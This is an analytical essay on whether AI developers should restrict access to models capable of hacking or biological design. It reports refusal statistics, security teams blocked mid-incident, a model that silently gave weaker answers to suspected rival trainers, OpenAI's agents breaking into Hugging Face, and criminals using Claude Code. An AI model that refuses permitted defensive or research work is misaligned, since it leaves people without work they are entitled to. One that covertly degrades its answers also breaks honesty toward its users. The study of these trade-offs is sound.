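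A single test can be misleading. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which also tests writing exploits. The second result would matter more to an attacker who needs a working exploit. A developer assessing what attackers could use instead of its model should therefore test the alternatives on the same steps of the same attack rather than rely on an average.

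None of these estimates covers biology, where the lag could be quite different. They also count from the day a closed model became public, but as Raschka points out, companies may have had equally capable private models earlier. A developer that gives a new model to selected defenders first can therefore create a longer head start than these estimates. Publishers of open weights can add a little time too. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

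The baseline can drift upward even when open-weight models stay about the same distance behind closed ones. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the lag for hacking had "broadly held" since July. But open-weight models had become considerably more capable, because the closed models they were following had improved so much in the spring. As a result, the models anyone could download had become much more dangerous.

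### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers before publishing it. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal undid only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from the previous model to the new one, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

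How much the lower score matters to an attacker depends on which tasks the model now fails. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the overall score doesn't show whether every task became a little less reliable or the model lost the ability to do certain tasks. In the first case, an attacker could try again, and the average number of attempts per success would rise by about 12%, from 1.10 to 1.23. In the second, retrying would not help, and attacks that depend on those tasks would need another tool or a skilled person.

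Even with the material removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a powerful alternative to restricted models. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's comparison of Kimi with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to a limited set of users. On a small simulated company network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, the true success rates on Doing Life could be from about 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either model might be better.

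Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If the failed attempts on Doing Life cost as much as the successful ones, an attacker would have spent $140 for each success there. The networks had no active defenders, so attacking a well-defended company would probably cost more or fail.

For attacks like these, restricting Mythos 5 made the cheapest AI help harder to get for about five months, from June until Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. The restriction now makes much less difference. But neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi could break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all twelve attempts. Restricting GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore still prevent attacks on networks that difficult. Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

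Moonshot's decision may have been worthwhile despite the modest fall in the score. When an open-weight model is the easiest route to an attack, its publisher can do more to make attacks harder than any developer of a closed model can. In the invented example, a change that made attackers using the open-weight model take 27 weeks instead of 25 would reduce successful attacks from 0.82 to 0.67 a year, while further safeguards on the closed model would prevent none.

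### Why capabilities get cheaper

Even if no developer published weights, the cost of reaching a given level of ability would still fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, identify two causes: newer chips deliver more computing for the same money, and better algorithms need less computing to train an equally good model. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

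Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of about 3.6 each year (2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6). At that pace, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million after two years and $2.2 million after three. The rates for language models may be different, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the two trends together reduce costs.

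Falling costs have two effects. More people and organisations can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). In the example above, a company that spent another $100 million two years later could train a model that would have cost $1.27 billion at the start. This is why the largest developers usually reach each new level of ability first, while smaller ones reach the levels below. In practice their lead can be even larger, because they have also increased their spending.

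For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, attackers can wait for a developer who can afford the training to publish a capable model, then pay only to run it. Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from at most a year earlier. The time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming cheap and widely available is called the adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare.

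The largest developers are usually the first to develop a dangerous capability, but some biological tools need little computing. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A university laboratory or small company could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool, and restricting the most expensive general models would not prevent that.

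The large developers' lead can also stop mattering for a particular harm. Once attackers can download a model that reliably breaks into badly defended companies, a more capable closed model helps them little against those companies. It may still help them against better-defended targets, so a developer has to check what else attackers could use for each kind of attack.

### Whether defenders can use their head start

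Defenders usually get a new capability before most attackers do, because the largest developers build it first and can choose whom to help. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly serious. That is equal to almost a fifth of the highly serious flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model cannot use those flaws against anyone who has updated.

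But the fixes can help attackers too. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox become public before most users receive them in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So defenders who find a flaw first may still lose their lead if they deliver the fix slowly.

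Open-weight models help some defenders directly. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Most hospitals lack skilled engineers like Hugging Face's, who can put a new model to work during an attack.

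Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, even when defenders have much more capable models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

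## Counting what a restriction costs

In the invented example, restricting the closed model prevented 0.53 successful attacks a year even when attackers could switch to an open-weight model. The argument's fifth premise is that the harm a restriction prevents outweighs the losses it causes. Testing that premise requires measuring both in the same units.

### The break-even test

Suppose each successful attack does $50 million of damage. Preventing 0.53 of them is then worth about $26.6 million a year, and the restriction is worth having only if it costs society less than that. This break-even cost depends on what else attackers can use. (The dollar figures use unrounded numbers of attacks.)

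| What attackers can use instead | Successes prevented a year | Break-even cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| No other model | 0.95 | $47.3 million |
| An open-weight model that half of them can run | 0.74 | $37.0 million |
| An open-weight model that all of them can run | 0.53 | $26.6 million |
| An open-weight model as good as the restricted one | 0 | $0 |

A developer can judge whether the costs are likely to exceed the limit even if it cannot measure them exactly. If 5,000 security teams each lose an hour a week to blocked requests, and an hour is worth $100, they lose $26 million a year, which is almost as much as the restriction's whole benefit. If the cost falls instead on 10 million ordinary users, the restriction breaks even when each user loses an average of $2.66.

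The total should include only losses to society as a whole. When a blocked customer switches to a rival model that does the job equally well, the developer loses a sale but society loses very little. An open-weight alternative therefore reduces both the losses from a restriction and its benefit, because honest users can switch to it too. A restriction can also increase the number of successful attacks by hampering defenders. If 0.6 more attacks succeed each year as a result, the restriction does more harm than good, even without counting the wasted hours.

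### A small chance of mass death

The $50 million figure leaves out the rare attack that does far more harm than the rest. Suppose that one success in 10,000 kills a million people, and that society would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Each success then causes 100 deaths on average, which adds $1 billion to the $50 million. The break-even cost rises to about $559 million a year, and 95% of that comes from a disaster that the restriction would prevent about once in 19,000 years. If only one success in a million is that deadly, the break-even cost is only $32 million a year.

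Nobody has the data to tell which of these two chances is right. A restriction that costs $20 million a year passes the test either way, but one that costs $100 million passes only if the higher chance is right. Estimates of real risks are no more precise. The top of Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is almost ninety times the bottom.

Some people would act on such estimates anyway, because a needless restriction can be reversed and an epidemic can't. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected to block many harmless requests, and accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

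Others reply that multiplying a large enough imagined harm by even a small guessed probability will justify almost any restriction. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. But they argue that it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does, since the predicted harm may never happen or may happen differently.

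Restrictions can also have rare and terrible consequences. A block on virology, for example, might delay a vaccine during a pandemic. An analyst who counts a million possible deaths from misuse but only wasted hours from a restriction has already decided in favor of the restriction. The possibility of mass death is a good reason to block detailed help with weapons, since that barely hinders honest users, but it is a weaker reason to block a whole science.

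### Blocked security work

Restrictions on hacking especially affect security workers, who handle the same code as attackers and ask many of the same questions. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining an exploit or unscrambling malicious code. The analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps during an attack, while an attacker with an unrestricted model loses no time. Bianco was writing for Cisco Talos, the research group of Cisco, which sells security products and may gain if customers stop trusting the big AI companies' models for this work.

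Hugging Face's experience also supports Cisco's complaint. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack commands to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

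The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords inside the company. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face did not report how long the switch took. The company added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused legitimate requests, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% for requests to strengthen a system's defences. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit"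 or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed the explanation. One likely reason is that attackers often claim to have permission too, and a model cannot check. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but a stranger's claim is still hard to check.

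A developer can check identities instead, but this also has drawbacks. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but its safeguards then interrupted the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several working days, handing over an identity document and giving up some control over how long Anthropic kept the data. This is one angry person's account, but it shows why someone who spends only an occasional hour on security might not bother to apply.

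Even verified professionals complain that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). In the same article, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group explains that blocking exploits hurts defenders because it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Trying the exploit again also shows whether a fix has worked.

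### Wide access or defenders first

Joshua Saxe concludes that developers should make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it before releasing it. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them.

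An espionage group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, and a criminal used it to extort 17. Anthropic's monitoring caught both, but only after they had broken into some of their targets. Wide access with monitoring hinders defenders less than a block does, but some attackers will be able to use the model before anyone stops them.

The alternative is to give defenders the model first, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. A developer that can admit only a few organisations can protect more by choosing software makers and security firms with thousands of customers, including small hospitals that could not use a powerful model safely themselves. If it admits too few defenders, flaws will remain that attackers can find once an open-weight model matches the restricted one.

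Saxe and the supporters of early access both want defenders to have the best tools. They disagree about whether defenders would fix things fast enough if attackers got the tools on the same day.

Bianco adds that defenders now accept restrictions without getting a much better model in return. An Anthropic test quoted by Willison (2026) offers some support for this. The open-weight GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy showed that the newest closed models are well ahead again, so defenders who switch to open-weight models give up some capability.

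### When cheaper attack and cheaper defence cancel out

If AI speeds up attack and defence by the same percentage, one side may still gain, because each has its own bottleneck. Suppose that when a flaw becomes public, attackers need 60 days to write a working exploit. The software maker needs 10 days to write a fix and its customers take another 20 to install it, so they are safe with 30 days to spare. A model then cuts the attackers' work to 5 days and the maker's to 1, but customers still take 20 days to install the fix. They are now protected after 21 days, which leaves them exposed for 16. Both sides' programming became at least ten times as fast, but the attackers gained because the defenders still had to wait for customers to install the fix.

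Tools that make flaws easier to find can favour defenders when they have time to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down the biggest shopping sites. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) likewise predicts that any solution will involve AI on the defenders' side, because AI lets people do damage that once required skill.

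The balance also differs between defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argues that it depends on what each organisation pays to build and run its capabilities. They conclude that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while poorer organisations with old systems fall further behind. A restriction could therefore help a hospital that could not have used the model anyway, because it would face fewer capable attackers. The same restriction could harm a bank whose security team would have used the model every day.

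In biology, easier defence is less likely to make up for easier attack. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and correct it the next day if it fails. A vaccine has to go through trials, a factory has to make every dose, and somebody has to inject it. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but more than a million people had already died. Design took only a small part of those months, so a model that designed the vaccines instantly would have saved little time.

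The more promising biological defences work before anyone is infected. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. Neither requires giving the public a model that answers every virology question. So the loss of defensive uses is a weaker objection to restricting models in biology than in hacking, though the harm to research may be a stronger one.

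### Refused research

Medical research often involves dangerous substances. Scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A filter that blocks questions about toxins would hinder work like this.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task for increasingly dangerous targets, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from tightly controlled organisms. A separate set of 15 requests was plainly harmful.

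| Model | Refused: human proteins | Refused: most dangerous targets | Refused: plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so on this test the extra refusals hindered researchers considerably without making anyone safer. Grok 4.20 refused all the plainly harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, which suggests that developers can block obvious misuse without hindering researchers much.

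But Weidener and colleagues used undisguised harmful requests, so they did not test how well Grok's narrower refusals would hold up against attackers who pass off a dangerous project as ordinary research. Developers make their filters broad partly to catch such attackers.

A refusal is more disruptive when a model is running a project by itself, because one refused step can stop the rest of the project. If a model refuses 5% of steps at random, a ten-step project has about a 60% chance of finishing without an interruption (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

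When Fable 5 blocks a biologist's request, it passes the request to a less capable model, so the biologist still gets an answer, though probably a weaker one. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter and cut these fallbacks by about 85%. By the company's later judgement, it could safely have allowed most of what it blocked at launch. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model, and acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

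It defends the broad filter on the grounds that building a precise one first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. If so, the filter's burden on biologists has to be weighed against the burden a delay would have placed on all the other users.

### Excluded countries and firms

Restrictions based on nationality impose costs on whole economies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

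Woodward and Rogoyski say that when a country is cut off in this way, its companies become less productive than competitors abroad and have weaker defences against attackers, who keep their own tools. In June, businesses that had built the models into their operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no right to compensation.

The loss to defenders is hard to estimate in dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which companies that used AI and automation extensively for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. If losing access to a model added that much to the cost of each breach, 14 breaches a year would cancel the $26.6 million benefit in the invented example. This probably overstates the loss, because companies that invest in AI tend to have better security in other ways, and most could switch to another model.

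Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings, so the danger to excluded countries lies mostly in the future. These countries can fall back on open-weight models, but governments could restrict those too. In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

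The greatest harm from a restriction may come from what countries do to avoid being cut off again. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own satellite navigation systems, for tens of billions of dollars altogether. A three-week interruption to an AI model could have a similar effect if it convinces allied governments that they need their own. They could instead adopt Chinese models, which Saxe considers a greater danger than misuse by attackers because the models would be running commands on computers that whole societies depend on.

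### Control over who gets access

Restricting a model gives power to whoever decides who may use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions after Mythos are concentrating control in a few companies and US agencies. It gives a small example of a company using this power badly. When Fable 5 launched, it gave weaker answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competing model. It did not tell them, so they could not object. Anthropic apologised and made the switch to weaker answers visible two days later.

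The Stimson Center has a similar worry about government. The June directive followed a public dispute between the administration and Anthropic over military use of Claude. A government that can switch off a company's product for safety reasons can also threaten to do so for other reasons, though the timing does not prove that the administration did so.

The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access takes money and attention away from fixing vulnerable systems. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But there is no evidence that the restrictions caused the proposed cut, and Anthropic combined its restriction with free use of its models for defenders. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

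Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June directive did all three. It responded to what attackers might do, it fell on a company and its customers, and officials imposed it by letter without publishing any criteria. When a company withholds its own model, the first two features may be present, but no government has bypassed ordinary lawmaking.

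Kapoor and Narayanan also expect government restrictions to escalate. Enforcing a ban on one closed model achieves little while people can download another model, so officials would next have to control open-weight models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids. This would help no matter which model attackers used, but it needs money and cooperation between many agencies, which they admit the US government has been bad at providing.

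No one can sensibly put a price on a shift in power, but the break-even test can still help. If a restriction prevents $26.6 million of harm a year and has measurable costs of $20 million a year, its supporters have to believe that the remaining $6.6 million justifies the added concentration of power.

### Narrow restrictions and friction

Supporters of restrictions reply that most users lose very little. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower.

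However, the average rate of interruptions can be low even if a few people are interrupted often. If security and biology together made up 4% of sessions and the filters interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered the filters. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic acknowledged that a new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For its later Opus models, Anthropic explains that the checks also cover files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

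A narrow filter can make fewer mistaken refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes one for genome-editing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The true rate of mistaken refusals for plans like these is probably no more than about 1%. But the plans followed fixed templates, and real scientists' requests vary more. A filter that refused nothing would also have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous plans this one would catch.

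Another reply is that a restriction can be useful even if people can get around it. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, points out that guns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores don't sell them next to the snacks. A small obstacle gives people time to drop a violent impulse. Miessler wants the models that billions of people use to refuse harmful requests, even though other models will not.

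The break-even table gives this reply some support. If friction keeps half of the attackers from finding and running the open-weight model, the restriction is worth $37 million a year instead of $26.6 million. The reply is strongest for impulsive acts and people with few technical skills. It is weaker for a biological attack that takes months, since anyone who persists that long has had plenty of time to reconsider.

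Friction also makes honest people give up, and some of them have much less patience than a determined attacker. An engineer who wants to fix one flaw quickly may abandon the job if approval takes several days, while a criminal who expects a large ransom will spend those days setting up another model. Before relying on friction, a developer therefore needs to know how long both groups will wait.

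## Choosing the form and length of a restriction

A developer that decides a restriction is justified still has to choose what kind to impose and how long to keep it. The choice depends partly on how many requests an attacker has to make, because each one gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. It also depends on whether defenders can repair the weakness the attacker wants to exploit. A delay of a few months may prevent an attack for good if they can, but it mostly postpones the danger if they can't.

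### Matching the restriction to the harm

Suppose a filter catches only 5% of harmful requests, and the developer bans an attacker after the first catch. Someone who needs 200 answers has about one chance in 28,000 of getting them all before a ban (0.95²⁰⁰), while someone who needs three has an 86% chance (0.95³). Real attackers open new accounts, so their odds of finishing a long project are better than this, but every ban delays them. Monitoring and bans therefore work best against long projects, such as planning a biological attack, and they let honest users keep using the model.

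Restrictions that rely on reviewing logs are much weaker against quick attacks. An AI agent that can break into a network after a single instruction may finish before anyone at the developer reads the logs. The developer has to stop the first request, either by blocking that kind of task for the general public or by checking who people are before giving them access to the model.

How long a restriction should last depends on how quickly defenders can fix the weakness that attackers would exploit. When a software maker can fix a flaw, the restriction needs to last only until customers have installed the fix. Nobody can update the human immune system so quickly, so lifting a restriction on help with viruses after six months would leave people nearly as vulnerable as before. Such a restriction has to last for years, and honest users will tolerate that only if it is narrow.

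| | Defenders can patch the weakness | Defenders cannot patch it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack needs many requests | Public release with monitoring and bans | Public release with narrow blocks and monitoring, kept for years |
| The attack needs few requests | Defenders get the model first, for months | Vetted access or no release, with regular reviews |

The bottom right-hand case is the hardest. An example would be a biological design tool that produced a dangerous design in response to a single request. No filter is reliable enough to stop every such request, and no fix would ever make the tool safe to release.

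All these choices require the developer to keep the model's weights private. A developer that plans to publish the weights can only remove dangerous material from the training data or delay publication.

Withholding a model from the public also leaves the risks inside the company. An employee could misuse the model, someone could steal its weights, or it could do damage during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were OpenAI's own. A company that considers a model too dangerous to release therefore still has to control what its own staff and systems do with it.

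### What a delay can buy

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the reasons for worrying about misuse: AI could make very destructive attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, and society is not ready to stop them. But Toner rejects the conclusion that governments should try to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

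Toner's argument depends on whether a restriction is meant to control whichever models are the most advanced or a fixed level of ability. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models, because building one takes an enormous computing cluster. A fixed level of ability is much harder to control, because it gets cheaper to reach every year. Preventing misuse requires this harder kind of control, since a model that could help a novice make smallpox would be just as dangerous once it was three generations old.

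Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive as they became less effective. The number of AI developers to watch also keeps growing. By 2024, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

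Toner's alternative is to make good use of the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes cheap and widely available. Developers can lengthen the useful part of this buffer by delaying the capability's spread, for instance by keeping their newest models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that defenders start sooner. Forecasting has the advantage that it doesn't burden honest users.

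If defenders need 18 months to prepare and attackers will be able to cause the harm in 7, society is exposed for 11 months. A restriction that delays attackers by three months cuts this to 8, and so does a forecast that lets defenders start three months earlier. If nobody prepares during the delay, the restriction still prevents attacks in that period, but attackers then face the same defences they would have faced three months earlier.

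Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the companies that run power grids could be unable to change quickly. The argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, and Toner doubts that people could adapt to that danger in the same way. A supporter of stricter controls could add that people can do little to adapt to an engineered pandemic. That is a good reason to seek a longer delay in biology than in hacking, but it doesn't make a permanent delay possible.

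### Who has to use the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers a way to list what people could do with the time a restriction provides. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Access restrictions limit the spread of the ability. The paper is mostly about the last three steps, where people can reduce harm without controlling the AI.

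It illustrates them with a criminal who uses AI to write phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign government. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the criminal sends fewer messages (avoidance). It could train staff to recognise the messages and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It could plant false documents on its servers, so whatever the criminal steals is less useful to the buyer (remedy).

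The framework helps people think of options, but it is not evidence that any of them work, and the paper makes no claim that they do. Toner also suggests projects for hacking and biology, while disclaiming expertise in either. Sorting these suggestions by who would have to carry them out gives a rough division of labour:

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Governments agree to pursue attackers across borders | DNA suppliers screen orders |
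| Defence | Developers and security firms find flaws, software makers fix them, customers install the fixes | Researchers develop vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy | Utilities keep spare systems and plans for rapid repair | Health agencies detect outbreaks early, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to expand vaccine production |

AI developers can help with several of these tasks but are directly responsible for only part of one. A developer that justifies a restriction by saying it gains time is therefore relying on other people to use that time, and should find out whether they have the money and staff to do so.

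### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. As evidence that the model was dangerous, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The claim soon gained some independent support when the model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a company in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

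Anthropic chose the participants itself. It started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

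Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also states that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 participants were at most one in a thousand of these. Other organisations may have software that only they can fix. For example, a hospital that runs its own outdated software does not benefit when others fix theirs.

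According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June. There may be good security reasons for this, since a public list would show attackers which organisations to target. But withholding the names also prevented outsiders from checking whether the company had missed an important industry or favoured its own customers.

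#### What defenders fixed

By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 software flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). A flaw is no less dangerous for having been found, however, until somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May:

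| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

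The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Maintainers have had little time to patch recently reported flaws, and they may decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. The count also leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software. But "patched" here means only that the maintainers released a fix, which many users may not have installed.

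Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 had been passed on to maintainers after this review. The security company VulnCheck examined earlier figures and found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. If others are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be too.

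Two days after the November count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's small comparison. That release ended the buffer for attacks at that level. About seven in eight of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched, though Kimi may not be able to find or exploit all of them.

Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down its reports. At the start of Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model use but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. More model use can help write patches, but somebody still has to review and release them.

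#### How the restriction changed

Anthropic had promised to report on the project within 90 days, and it published a first update in May. It set no date for ending the restriction, but said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The company then judged for itself whether it had met that condition. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released a public model of the same class and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Without a published test for "robust enough", outsiders could not tell what had changed between the two statements. The safeguards may have been ready, and the earlier statement may have been out of date when it appeared.

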